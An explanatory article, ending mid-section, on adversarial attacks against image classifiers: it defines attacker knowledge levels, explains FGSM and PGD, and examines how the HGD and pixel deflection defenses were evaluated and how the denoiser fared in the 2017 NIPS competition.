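# White-box breaks of image-classifier defenses that were tested only against black-box or transfer attacks

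## What separates a black-box attacker from a white-box one?

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. Image classifiers assign a picture one label from a fixed list, and the alteration that fools them can be too small for a person to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made barely visible changes to assorted photographs that caused AlexNet, a leading network at the time, to label them all as ostriches.

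Two defenses presented at CVPR 2018, a computer vision conference, alter an image before the classifier sees it. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) cleans the image with a trained network, and pixel deflection randomly replaces some pixels with near neighbors and then smooths the result. Both did well in their designers' tests, but Athalye and Carlini reduced the accuracy of both to 0% in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018). Their attacks used full knowledge of the defenses, while the attackers in the original tests knew much less. A defense's measured accuracy can therefore depend heavily on what the attacker is allowed to know, and different authors use "white-box" and "black-box" to mean different levels of knowledge.

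### The budget and the two basic attacks

An attacker who could change an image at will could replace it entirely, so researchers limit the change. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. Digital images usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a budget of 4 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 4. In symbols, the altered image x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original and ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute difference at any position. Some papers limit the Euclidean (ℓ2) distance instead. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such limits match real threats poorly, but value them because they make a claim precise enough to test.

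An attack is then a search, inside the budget, for an image that the classifier gets wrong. The simplest one in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here θ is the network's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and y is the correct label. The loss L grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss.

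Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small steps suffice. The model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight, the total shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays fixed, and a color image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

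Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The image after t steps is xᵗ, and α is the step size, usually smaller than ε. The projection Π_ε moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. The search starts from a random point inside the budget. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow a curved loss surface better than FGSM's single step can. One of Mądry and colleagues' networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM at ε = 8 and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. Both methods also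 have targeted versions, which lower the loss for one chosen wrong label instead of raising it for the right one.

Both formulas contain θ. Someone who lacks the parameters cannot compute the gradient, at least not directly.

### Attacking a stand-in

The oldest way around this is to compute the attack on a different network, called a surrogate model. The attacker trains or downloads the surrogate, runs FGSM or PGD on it, and sends the resulting images to the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it works because an adversarial image that fools one network often fools another.

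Szegedy and colleagues saw adversarial images transfer between networks in their first experiments. They trained two networks of different sizes on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, until neither made any mistakes on the training images. They then altered those images to fool one network and tested them on the other. The smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the images made for the larger one, and the larger network misclassified 6.6% of those made for the smaller. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network. Adversarial images also transferred between networks that had no training images in common.

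Transfer rates vary widely, though. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, their report on a contest that Google Brain ran in 2017, write that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the two models and the data. A stronger attack on the surrogate is not necessarily stronger on the target. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, note that iterative attacks do more damage than one-step attacks to the model they are aimed at but transfer less often. Transfer also depends heavily on how closely the surrogate resembles the target, so it matters a great deal whether a "black-box" attacker knows how the target was built.

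### Who knows what

We can treat the defended model as one function, h(x) = f(g(x)), where g cleans or scrambles the image x and f classifies the result.

An oblivious attacker does not know that the defense g exists. It may have every parameter of f and run PGD flawlessly, but it attacks only f. All other attackers know about g, and any attack they design around its method is defense-aware, whether or not they have its parameters.

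Tramèr and colleagues give formal definitions for the rest in an appendix. They describe the making of a model as

$$h \leftarrow \text{train}(\mathcal{H}, X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{train}}, r)$$

where 𝓗 is the architecture, X_train and Y_train are the training images and their labels, r is the randomness in the training run, and "train" is the whole training procedure. Every attacker can draw fresh images from the same distribution as the training data. What else they get depends on the type:

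- A white-box adversary gets everything: the procedure, the architecture, the training data, r, and the finished parameters h.
- A non-interactive black-box adversary gets the procedure and the architecture, and must work out the attack locally. This is the transfer attacker.
- An interactive black-box adversary gets the same two things and may also send inputs of their choice to the target and read the answers. This is the query attacker.

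Under the non-interactive definition, a black-box attacker knows more than the name suggests, including which defense is in place and how it was trained, but not the model's parameters or the randomness used in training. The definition also excludes the exact training images, although Tramèr and colleagues let their own attackers use them. They reveal the training procedure because it can include the defense itself, as in adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data. If the defense is a denoiser, the attacker can train another one by the same procedure, put it in front of a classifier, and run PGD on the pair.

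Query attacks differ in what the target returns. If it returns scores (a probability or similar number for each class), the attacker can nudge the image and estimate the gradient from how the scores change, without seeing θ. If it returns only the winning label, the attacker can't estimate the gradient this way, but Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) showed in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that an attack can succeed with labels alone. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, sorts them into transfer-based, score-based and label-only. An attacker can also combine these approaches by using the target's answers to train a better surrogate.

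Some defenses, such as pixel deflection, make new random choices each time they process an image, and even a white-box attacker usually can't see those choices in advance. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the choices but not the individual draws. This randomness is separate from r, which is the randomness of the training run and is fixed before any attack. The paper also lists what a defender might reveal or keep secret, instead of defining the "box" terms again. The table does the same for the four attackers, and its transfer and query columns follow Tramèr and colleagues.

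| | Oblivious | Transfer | Query | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a defense is present | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Knows its method and architecture | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Sees the defended model's answers | no | no | yes, as scores or labels | yes |
| Knows the defended model's parameters | no, but may know the bare classifier's | no | no | yes |
| Knows the random draws at test time | no | no | no | no, only their distribution |

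### One word, several attackers

Researchers have not always kept to these distinctions. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses "black-box" and "oblivious" almost interchangeably for any attack without direct access to the model. It describes the black-box attacker of the 2017 competition as having no access to the model and not knowing which defense it uses.

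A year earlier, Carlini and Wagner had distinguished the two in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, which tested ten schemes for detecting adversarial images. Their "zero-knowledge" attacker is unaware of the detector. Their "limited-knowledge" attacker, also called black-box, knows the scheme and how it was trained but lacks the trained detector and the exact training data. To simulate the limited-knowledge attacker against one scheme, they split the training set in half, trained a defended network on each half, and used one as the attacker's surrogate and the other as the target. Athalye and Carlini likewise argue, for HGD and pixel deflection, that a black-box attacker may know the defense is there and that only its exact parameters stay private.

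The definition of a black-box attack can decide whether a defense counts as broken. Suppose someone reads the HGD paper, trains a denoiser from its description, and attacks their own copy. This is a black-box attack by the definition in Tramèr and colleagues, but by the description of the competition in Uesato and colleagues, the attacker knows too much for it to count as one. If a defense survived every attack of the competition's kind but fell to this one, its designers could still report, accurately by their own definition, that it is robust to black-box attacks.

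Other papers draw the boundary elsewhere. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses "translucent-box" for an attacker who knows the whole training process but not the parameters, and "black-box" for one who can only query the model. HGD's designers used "white-box" for attacks by someone unaware of the denoiser, though they acknowledged that Carlini and Wagner called such attacks "oblivious". Definitions still varied in 2025. *Divided We Fall* (2025) defines a black-box attacker as one who can query the model but knows nothing about it, including whether any defense is present. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes a scale of up to four categories: white-box, gray-box, black-box and "no-box".

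### The implication runs one way

If a defended model is robust to every white-box attack within a given budget, it is also robust to every black-box attack within that budget, because a white-box attacker can always ignore the parameters and do exactly what a black-box attacker would have done. Carlini and colleagues state this implication and add that it does not hold in reverse.

Passing a white-box test supports a black-box claim only if the white-box attack was a good one. Carlini and Wagner write that if the white-box attack fails, the black-box one will fail as well. That holds for the best possible white-box attack, but nobody runs every attack, and it can be false of the one that was tried. Tramèr and colleagues found a clear case on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They attacked an Inception v3 network that had been trained to resist one-step attacks, using a budget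 of 16. A one-step white-box attack made the network err on 26.6% of images, while the same attack, computed on an undefended Inception v4 and transferred, made it err on 36.3%. Training had bent the loss surface close to each image, so the network's own gradient was a worse guide for the attack than another network's. This is gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues treat a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a warning sign of it.

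The converse fails because a model can have adversarial examples close to nearly every image even when a less informed attacker can't find them. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which classifies 87.3% of clean images correctly, shows how wide the gap can be. They attacked it with seven-step PGD at ε = 8, changing only the network on which they computed the attack. When they used a copy with ordinary training, which is roughly what an oblivious attacker would do, accuracy was 86.0%. It fell to 64.2% when they used a copy that had independently gone through the same defensive training, as the non-interactive definition allows. With the network's own parameters, it fell to 50.0%, and to 45.8% when they ran PGD for 20 steps at the same ε.

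That network was built to withstand white-box attacks, whereas Tramèr and colleagues trained theirs mainly against transferred images. The gap between transferred and white-box attacks is larger for their networks. One Inception v3 network misclassified 23.6% of clean images and 34.0% under the worst of 20 transferred attacks. Against a one-step white-box attack that starts with a small random change to the image, they report error rates similar to those of the earlier Inception v3, which misclassified 64.8%.

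## What did the denoiser and pixel deflection do, and what did they claim?

Tramèr and colleagues hardened their networks by training them on adversarial images. HGD and pixel deflection instead alter the image before it reaches the classifier. This takes much less computation and lets the defender keep using an ordinary, publicly available classifier. In both papers, the designers computed every attack on a classifier without the denoiser or pixel replacement. They still called many of these attacks "white-box", so their claims are hard to interpret without the details of the tests.

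### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) treated an adversarial image as a clean image plus a little noise, which a second network could learn to estimate and subtract. They argued that this is easier to learn than adversarial training, in which one network must learn both to classify clean images and to resist attacks. Their default classifier was a pretrained Inception v3 with fixed parameters.

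They tried two designs for the denoiser. An autoencoder squeezes the image through a narrow middle stage and rebuilds it from what is left. It lost so much detail that the classifier's accuracy on clean images dropped from 76.7% to 58.3%. The design they kept was a U-Net, a type of network that other researchers had used to segment medical images. It also shrinks the image and enlarges it again, but side connections carry fine detail from each stage of the shrinking half to the stage of the same resolution in the enlarging half. Their version halves the resolution four times, restores it in four steps, and ends with a layer that outputs a map of the estimated noise. If x\* is the attacked image and dx̂ is the estimated noise, the denoised image is

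$$\hat{x} = x^{*} - d\hat{x}$$

The U-Net therefore has to produce only the noise, and the rest of the picture passes through unchanged. Clean accuracy with it was 75.3%.

The obvious way to train such a network is to compare the denoised image with the clean original, pixel by pixel:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_1$$

This loss adds up the absolute differences between the two images. On the attacks that Liao and colleagues called white-box, at ε = 16, the U-Net reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, while the autoencoder reduced it only to 0.0360. But the classifier's accuracy was 36.7% with the autoencoder and only 13.8% with the U-Net, slightly below the 14.4% with no defense.

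To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured how much the noise changed the classifier's activations at each layer, averaged over 30 adversarial images. The U-Net removed much of the noise from the pixels, but the effect of what remained grew from layer to layer, which they call the error amplification effect. At the top layer, the change was close to that caused by the original adversarial noise and much larger than that caused by random noise. This fits the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which many tiny changes matter because they all push the output the same way. If a denoiser shrinks each change without altering its direction, the changes still push the output the same way.

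The U-Net tended to underestimate the noise. In their supplement, Liao and colleagues tried subtracting twice the estimate, which raised accuracy on the same attacks from 13.8% to 50.8% but lowered clean accuracy to 73.7%. Underestimation was therefore a large part of the problem, but not all of it.

### Training the denoiser through the classifier

Their solution was to compare what the classifier computes from the two images, instead of the images themselves:

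$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert_1$$

Here f_l(x) is the output of layer l of the classifier, the "high-level representation" in HGD's name. A pixel error now adds little to the denoiser's loss if it hardly affects that layer, and a lot if the classifier would amplify it.

Liao and colleagues built three versions of the denoiser. The feature-guided version compares activations at the topmost convolutional layer, just before the final classification step. The logit-guided version compares the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. These two need only a clean image and its attacked copy. The label-guided version also needs the correct label, because it uses the ordinary classification loss. They chose the logit-guided version as their default for its balance between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on attacked ones.

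During training, the gradient of this loss passes back through the classifier and into the denoiser. Both networks are differentiable, so anyone who has both can also compute the gradient with respect to the input pixels.

HGD's output images contain more pixel noise than the adversarial images it receives, so it isn't much of a denoiser in the usual sense. Liao and colleagues found that its corrections correlate strongly with the attacker's changes but tend to overshoot them, and that it also adds other changes that help the classifier. They suggest thinking of it as an "anti-adversarial transformer", which turns a hard image into an easy one without restoring the original.

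Liao and colleagues built the training set entirely from attacked images. They took 30,000 ImageNet photographs, 30 from each of the 1,000 classes, and attacked each one in seven ways, which gave 210,000 images. Four of the attacks were FGSM, computed on Inception v3, on Inception-ResNet v2, on a 50-layer ResNet, and on all three together. The other three were iterative versions of FGSM with two, four and eight steps, each computed on the three networks together. The researchers drew the budget at random from the whole numbers 1 to 16.

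HGD required much less training than ensemble adversarial training, the method of Tramèr and colleagues. It needed fewer than 30 passes over 210,000 images, while ensemble adversarial training used all 1.2 million ImageNet training images for about 200 passes.

### HGD's results

For testing, Liao and colleagues built two sets of attacked images from 10,000 other photographs, each at budgets of 4 and 16. The "white-box" set used FGSM computed on Inception v3 and a four-step iterative attack computed on Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 and the ResNet together. The "black-box" set used the same two methods computed on Inception v4, which was not used to train the denoiser. The table gives their reported accuracy, averaged over the two attacks in each set.

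| Defense | Clean images | "White-box" set, ε = 4 | "White-box" set, ε = 16 | "Black-box" set, ε = 4 | "Black-box" set, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| U-Net trained on pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| HGD, feature-guided | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
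| HGD, logit-guided | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| HGD, label-guided | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

At ε = 16, the logit-guided version was 69.2% accurate on the first set and 72.2% on the second, compared with 14.4% and 41.0% for the undefended classifier. The logit-guided version lowered accuracy on clean images by only half a percentage point. The label-guided version was more accurate on some attacked images than on clean ones, perhaps because it was never trained on clean images.

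The "white-box" set was less of a test than its name implies, because both of its attacks were among the seven used for training, with the same methods and the same networks, and only the photographs were new. The "black-box" set was a better test because it used a new network, Inception v4, though its attack methods had also been used in training. Liao and colleagues partly acknowledge the issue, writing that HGD's ability depends on how representative its training attacks are and that they hope to find a better set in later work.

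Averaging also hides some variation. Liao and colleagues list the results for each attack in the supplement. The logit-guided version's lowest accuracy across the two test sets was 64.1%, under the four-step attack on three networks at ε = 16.

Liao and colleagues also ran a harder transfer test, computing attacks on five networks at once, none of which they had used to train this denoiser. Against the one-step FGSM attack at ε = 16, HGD kept 70.5% accuracy and the adversarially trained network kept 50.2%. Against a somewhat stronger eight-step iterative attack at the same budget, HGD scored 59.4% and the adversarially trained network 59.3%, both far above the bare classifier's 22.8%. Liao and colleagues say HGD won this experiment "by a large margin", but at this budget that is true only for FGSM.

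HGD also worked on classifiers, classes and surrogates outside its training set, which suggests that it had learned something fairly general about these attacks. Liao and colleagues put a denoiser trained with Inception v3 in front of a ResNet, and at ε = 16 it raised accuracy from 38.4% to 71.7% on the "white-box" set and from 48.6% to 72.7% on the "black-box" set. A denoiser trained with the ResNet itself did only slightly better. They also trained one on 750 of the ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250, where accuracy was 65.7% and 72.2% on the two sets. A feature-guided version won the defense track of the 2017 Google Brain competition. However, all of the attackers in these experiments ignored the denoiser.

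### Replacing pixels at random

In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) proposed pixel deflection, a defense that uses no trained denoiser. They started from two observations. Classifiers tolerate small amounts of natural noise, such as camera sensor noise, and attacks usually spread their changes over the whole image regardless of where the object is. Scrambling part of the background might therefore disrupt the attack more than the classification.

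The basic operation replaces a randomly chosen pixel's value with that of another pixel chosen at random from a small square window around it. Prakash and colleagues did this to 100 pixels per image, about 0.1% of the total, with a window size of 10. Copying a random neighbor worked better than the alternatives they tried. Averaged over six attacks, it gave 87.5% accuracy at this window size, compared with 72.3% for the neighborhood's mean and 64.4% for its minimum.

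To spare the object, the defense needs a rough idea of where it is. A class activation map provides one. It takes the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer, weights each by its importance for a given class, and adds them up, which produces a heat map of the regions that support that class. An adversarial image complicates this because the network's top class is probably wrong. Prakash and colleagues noticed that attacks tend to leave the other leading classes in place, so they average the maps of the top five, halving the weight at each rank:

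$$\hat{M}(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{M_{c_i}(x,y)}{2^{i}}$$

Here x and y are coordinates in the image, and M_{c_i} is the map for the class ranked i. The defense rescales the map so that its largest value is 1. For each pixel it has picked, it looks up the map's value v and draws a random number between 0 and 1. It replaces the pixel only if v is below that number, so the chance of replacement is 1 − v. This means it will almost always keep a pixel at the center of the object and replace one in an empty corner.

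The last stage smooths the result. The defense separates brightness from color and applies a wavelet transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of small patterns, each with its own location, orientation and scale. It then reduces the size of every coefficient X̂ by a threshold T and sets the ones that are smaller than T to zero:

$$Q(\hat{X}) = \operatorname{sign}(\hat{X}) \cdot \max(0,\ |\hat{X}| - T), \qquad T \approx \frac{\sigma^{2}}{\sigma_x}$$

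σ is the assumed level of noise, which Prakash and colleagues set to 0.04, and σ_x measures the spread of the image's own coefficients in each group. This way of choosing T, called BayesShrink, smooths less where the image has strong detail. The defense then reverses the transform and passes the image to the classifier. Because the random choices differ on every run, Prakash and colleagues also report the majority answer over ten runs.

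### Pixel deflection's results

The main pixel deflection experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 that classified 76% of them correctly. The researchers discarded the rest, so accuracy without an attack starts at 100%. HGD's figures count all images and start at 76.7%, so the two sets of numbers are hard to compare directly. A pixel deflection score of 81.5% corresponds to about 62% of the original 1,000 photographs.

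Prakash and colleagues ran six untargeted attacks. Two were FGSM and its iterative version, IGSM. DeepFool, L-BFGS and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest ℓ2 change that fools the classifier, and JSMA alters the pixels that most influence its output.

| Attack | No defense | Pixel deflection, one run | Pixel deflection, majority of ten | ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 0 |
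| FGSM | 20.0% | 79.9% | 81.5% | 0.05 |
| IGSM | 14.1% | 83.7% | 83.7% | 0.03 |
| DeepFool | 26.3% | 86.3% | 90.3% | 0.02 |
| JSMA | 25.5% | 91.5% | 97.0% | 0.02 |
| L-BFGS | 12.1% | 88.0% | 91.6% | 0.02 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.8% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 0.04 |

With larger changes, which Prakash and colleagues say are visible, accuracy over ten runs fell to 70.4% for FGSM at 0.12 and 72.5% for IGSM at 0.09. The VGG-19 and Inception v3 classifiers gave results similar to ResNet-50's.

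These budgets are in "normalized" root-mean-square error, for which the paper gives no formula. If "normalized" only means that pixel values are scaled to between 0 and 1, FGSM at 0.05 moves every value by about 13 steps out of 255. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) used another definition in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, dividing the ℓ2 size of the change by the ℓ2 size of the image. On their scale, an attack with ε = 0.03, or about 8 steps, measures 0.075, so 0.05 would be closer to 5 steps. Any comparison with HGD therefore depends on which definition the paper used.

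Prakash and colleagues also tested the two halves of the defense separately. Against IGSM, wavelet smoothing alone gave 31.2% accuracy and pixel replacement alone gave 82.4%, so nearly all of the protection came from copying 100 pixels. Copying only ten pixels, with smoothing, still gave 78.4%. Surprisingly, such a small disturbance could undo an attack, which suggests that the adversarial images were very fragile.

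This may be partly because IGSM, in these tests, stopped as soon as it found an image that fooled the bare classifier. Such an image tends to lie just across the boundary between two classes, so a small random change can push it back.

PGD need not stop there, but Prakash and colleagues did not test it. They write that it had proved strong on small images, such as those in CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but does "not scale well to large images". This reason is weak because IGSM, which they did run on large images, uses the same update and per-pixel limit, and a step of either attack takes one gradient computation. The attacks differ mainly in PGD's random starting point and IGSM's early stop. Prakash and colleagues also left out targeted attacks because they considered them harder to generate and easier to defend against.

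### What the two papers claimed

In their abstract, Liao and colleagues list three advantages of HGD over ensemble adversarial training, the first being that the protected classifier is "more robust to either white-box or black-box adversarial attacks". In their conclusion, they again describe the method as very robust against both.

Liao and colleagues call an attack "white-box" if the attacker computes it on the target model, or on a group of networks that includes it. By "target model" they mean Inception v3 without the denoiser, so their definition is narrower than a reader of the abstract would expect. In the supplement, they put a denoiser in front of an adversarially trained network and again computed the new "white-box" attacks on the network without the denoiser.

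Liao and colleagues concede the point in a footnote in the main paper, writing that the white-box attacks "should be called oblivious attacks according to Carlini and Wagner's definition". This is accurate, but it considerably changes the meaning of the abstract's first claim. Carlini and Wagner had described oblivious attacks as the weakest of their three threat models and said that any defense should handle them trivially. They had also shown that a good result against such attacks can mean little. One detector of adversarial digits caught 98.5% of the images from an oblivious attacker, but when Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average than the undefended network required.

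Liao and colleagues never withdraw the white-box claim, though they say black-box attacks matter more in practice because white-box attacks are less likely against real systems. Even if the paper is read as proposing a black-box defense with some careless terminology, its black-box test was narrow. The attacker did not have Inception v3's parameters and ignored the denoiser. They did not try a transfer attack through a second denoiser, which the non-interactive definition allows.

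Pixel deflection's claim is more ambitious in one way, because its introduction implies protection against attackers who know about the defense, although the experiments include no such attackers. In the introduction, Prakash and colleagues say they consider white-box attacks, in which the attacker can see the classifier's weights. They then point out that attackers can easily defeat a differentiable defense by "differentiating through" it, and they present their own as non-differentiable. That argument concerns attackers who know about the defense, since an attacker who didn't would differentiate only through the classifier.

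In the results section, Prakash and colleagues describe the six attacks in the main table as white-box. They later compare their defense with others in a table whose caption limits it to "Black-box attacks, where the attack model is not aware of the defense techniques". Both tables use the same kind of attack. The attacker has all of the classifier's weights, which is why "white-box" seemed to fit, but does not know about the pixel replacement, which is why "black-box" did too.

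The same caption notes that Prakash and colleagues left out two attacks on one of the rival defenses, which resizes and pads each image at random. Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced that defense in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) and tested it against three attackers. The "vanilla" attacker is unaware of the defense. The other two know about the random resizing and padding and compute their attacks through it, using either one fixed pattern or several patterns together. Prakash and colleagues kept only the vanilla attack. This made the comparison consistent, since they had no defense-aware results of their own, but Xie, Zhang and colleagues had already shown how to run such a test on a randomized defense.

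Guo and colleagues called the same oblivious attacker, who knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the defense, "gray-box". They also argued that randomness and non-differentiable steps would make their defense hard to circumvent. So the reasoning behind pixel deflection was common at the time, though that does not make the tests stronger.

Liao and colleagues claimed that their denoiser, HGD, was robust to both white-box and black-box attacks. They tested it against oblivious attacks, which are computed on the protected classifier without its defense, and against transfer attacks from other networks that had no denoiser. Prakash and colleagues claimed to address white-box attacks with pixel deflection. They tested it against oblivious attacks but not against transfer attacks from a separate network. Neither group tried a query attack, or a transfer attack computed on a surrogate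 with its own copy of the defense.

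## What did winning the 2017 competition show?

Liao and colleagues chose every attack in their own tests of HGD, but in the contest that HGD won, other teams wrote the attacks and competed to make them strong. The result could therefore be better evidence than any of the designers' own measurements. The contest was part of the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference. Google Brain researchers organized it and collected the entries through the data science competition site Kaggle. Several of the top teams, including HGD's, helped Kurakin and colleagues write the report on the contest.

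### How the contest worked

Contest entrants submitted programs in three tracks, for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defenses. An attack program received clean photographs, a perturbation budget and, in the targeted track, a wrong label to aim for. It had 500 seconds to alter each batch of 100 images. The organizers ran all the attacks first and then ran every defense on the resulting images. Each attack therefore produced one altered version of each photograph, which had to work against more than a hundred defenses, and could not query any of them. This attacker has even less information than the non-interactive attacker that Tramèr and colleagues define.

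The organizers drew the budget for each batch at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16, and clipped any image that exceeded it. They used 5,000 secret photographs for the final round and gave entrants another 1,000 for development. None of these photographs had appeared in a public dataset. The organizers labeled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand.

The contest's images were also easier to classify than those in the standard ImageNet test. One network that Tramèr and colleagues had trained classified 97.9% of the clean contest images correctly, compared with 79.8% on the ImageNet test. This makes contest scores look much better than the figures in the HGD paper.

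Three optional development rounds took place in August and September 2017, and only the final round, with a deadline of October 1, counted toward the ranking. It had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses. The score of a defense d was its average accuracy over all valid attacks:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\right]$$

Here A is the set of attacks that finished on every image, N is 5,000, I_k is the k-th photograph and y_k is its correct label. The bracket equals 1 if the defense gives the right label and 0 otherwise. After the contest, the organizers also computed each defense's worst-case accuracy, which is its accuracy under the single most damaging attack:

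$$\text{worst}(d) = \min_{a \in A}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\right]$$

This second number had no effect on the ranking.

### HGD's entry and the final table

The winning entry was bigger than the single denoiser used in most of the HGD paper's experiments. Liao and colleagues trained a separate feature-guided denoiser for each of four pretrained classifiers and averaged the four sets of logits. They trained the denoisers on 14 kinds of attack, all at ε = 16 and mostly iterative attacks on several networks at once.

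Two of the four classifiers had already gone through ensemble adversarial training. We can't tell from the contest how much of the entry's accuracy came from the denoisers, because the averaging and the adversarially trained networks would have helped without them.

Kurakin and colleagues list the top five defenses, the entry with the best worst-case accuracy, and the best of the baselines that the organizers had supplied:

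| Rank | Entry | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HGD (team TSAIL) | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Ensemble adversarially trained baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

HGD clearly won on average accuracy. Its error rate was 4.7%, compared with 7.6% for the runner-up, and it was faster than the other four entries in the top five. Against the attack that worked best on it, though, HGD classified only about one image in eight correctly, and the entry with the highest accuracy by this worst-case measure came 24th.

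### What one bad attack costs

The two columns can differ this much because a single attack has very little weight in the average. HGD's raw score of 691,044 correct answers and normalized score of 0.953164 imply 725,000 possible points, or 145 attacks at 5,000 images each. Entrants had submitted 156, so the organizers must have left out 11, presumably because those attacks crashed or ran out of time.

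Under its worst attack, HGD classified 592 of the 5,000 images correctly. Without that attack, its average would have been

$$\frac{691{,}044 - 592}{144 \times 5{,}000} \approx 95.9\%$$

An attack that almost completely defeated HGD thus lowered its score by about 0.6 percentage points, while its lead over the runner-up was almost 3 points. HGD would still have won if four more attacks had each reduced its accuracy to 0% without harming the runner-up.

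Most of the other attacks seem to have barely affected HGD. By the same arithmetic, its error rate averaged 4.1% across the 144 attacks other than the worst one. In *CAAD 2018*, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) ran the HGD entry on the 1,000 development images with no attack, and it misclassified 1.7% of them. If the secret photographs were about as easy to classify, the 144 attacks added only two or three percentage points of error on average.

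One reason is that 65 of the 156 submitted attacks were targeted. Kurakin and colleagues describe targeted attacks as much weaker than untargeted ones, but the targeted attacks still counted in full toward the defenses' averages. Another reason is that the attacks resembled HGD's training data. According to Sharma and colleagues, most entrants ran an iterative gradient attack against a group of networks, and HGD's denoisers had learned mainly from attacks of that kind.

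The attacks that hurt HGD most were probably of a different kind. Kurakin and colleagues don't name the one that reduced it to 11.8%. But Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) later tested HGD against five of the best attacks from the contest, at a larger budget, and found it mainly vulnerable to two of them (*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*). One came from Preferred Networks, a Japanese company whose team had trained a neural network to turn a photograph directly into an adversarial image. The HGD paper suggests adding attacks of this type to the denoiser's training in future. The other came from a competitor with the username toshi-k. It was an iterative attack that smoothed the gradient across neighboring pixels, and so also smoothed the changes to the image (toshi-k, *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*).

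The scoring gave attackers little reason to look for HGD's weaknesses. An attack's score was its average success over all valid defenses, and the same division gives 105 of them. An attack that fooled HGD on every image but no other defense would have scored below 1%, while plain FGSM, one of the supplied baselines, scored 34.6%. It made more sense to target weaknesses that most defenses shared. One participant later analyzed the results with a method modeled on PageRank, Google's system for ranking web pages. Preferred Networks, fourth in the official ranking, came first in that analysis and took this to mean that its attack was especially effective against the top defenses.

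### The baseline that lost its secrecy

Many of the defenses shared the baseline in the last row of the table, an Inception-ResNet v2 network that Tramèr and colleagues had hardened with ensemble adversarial training. In the first development round, it came first of 70 submissions with 95.3%, and the second-placed defense had 89.9%. Tramèr and colleagues then published its weights in a file dated August 18, 2017, about two and a half weeks after that round.

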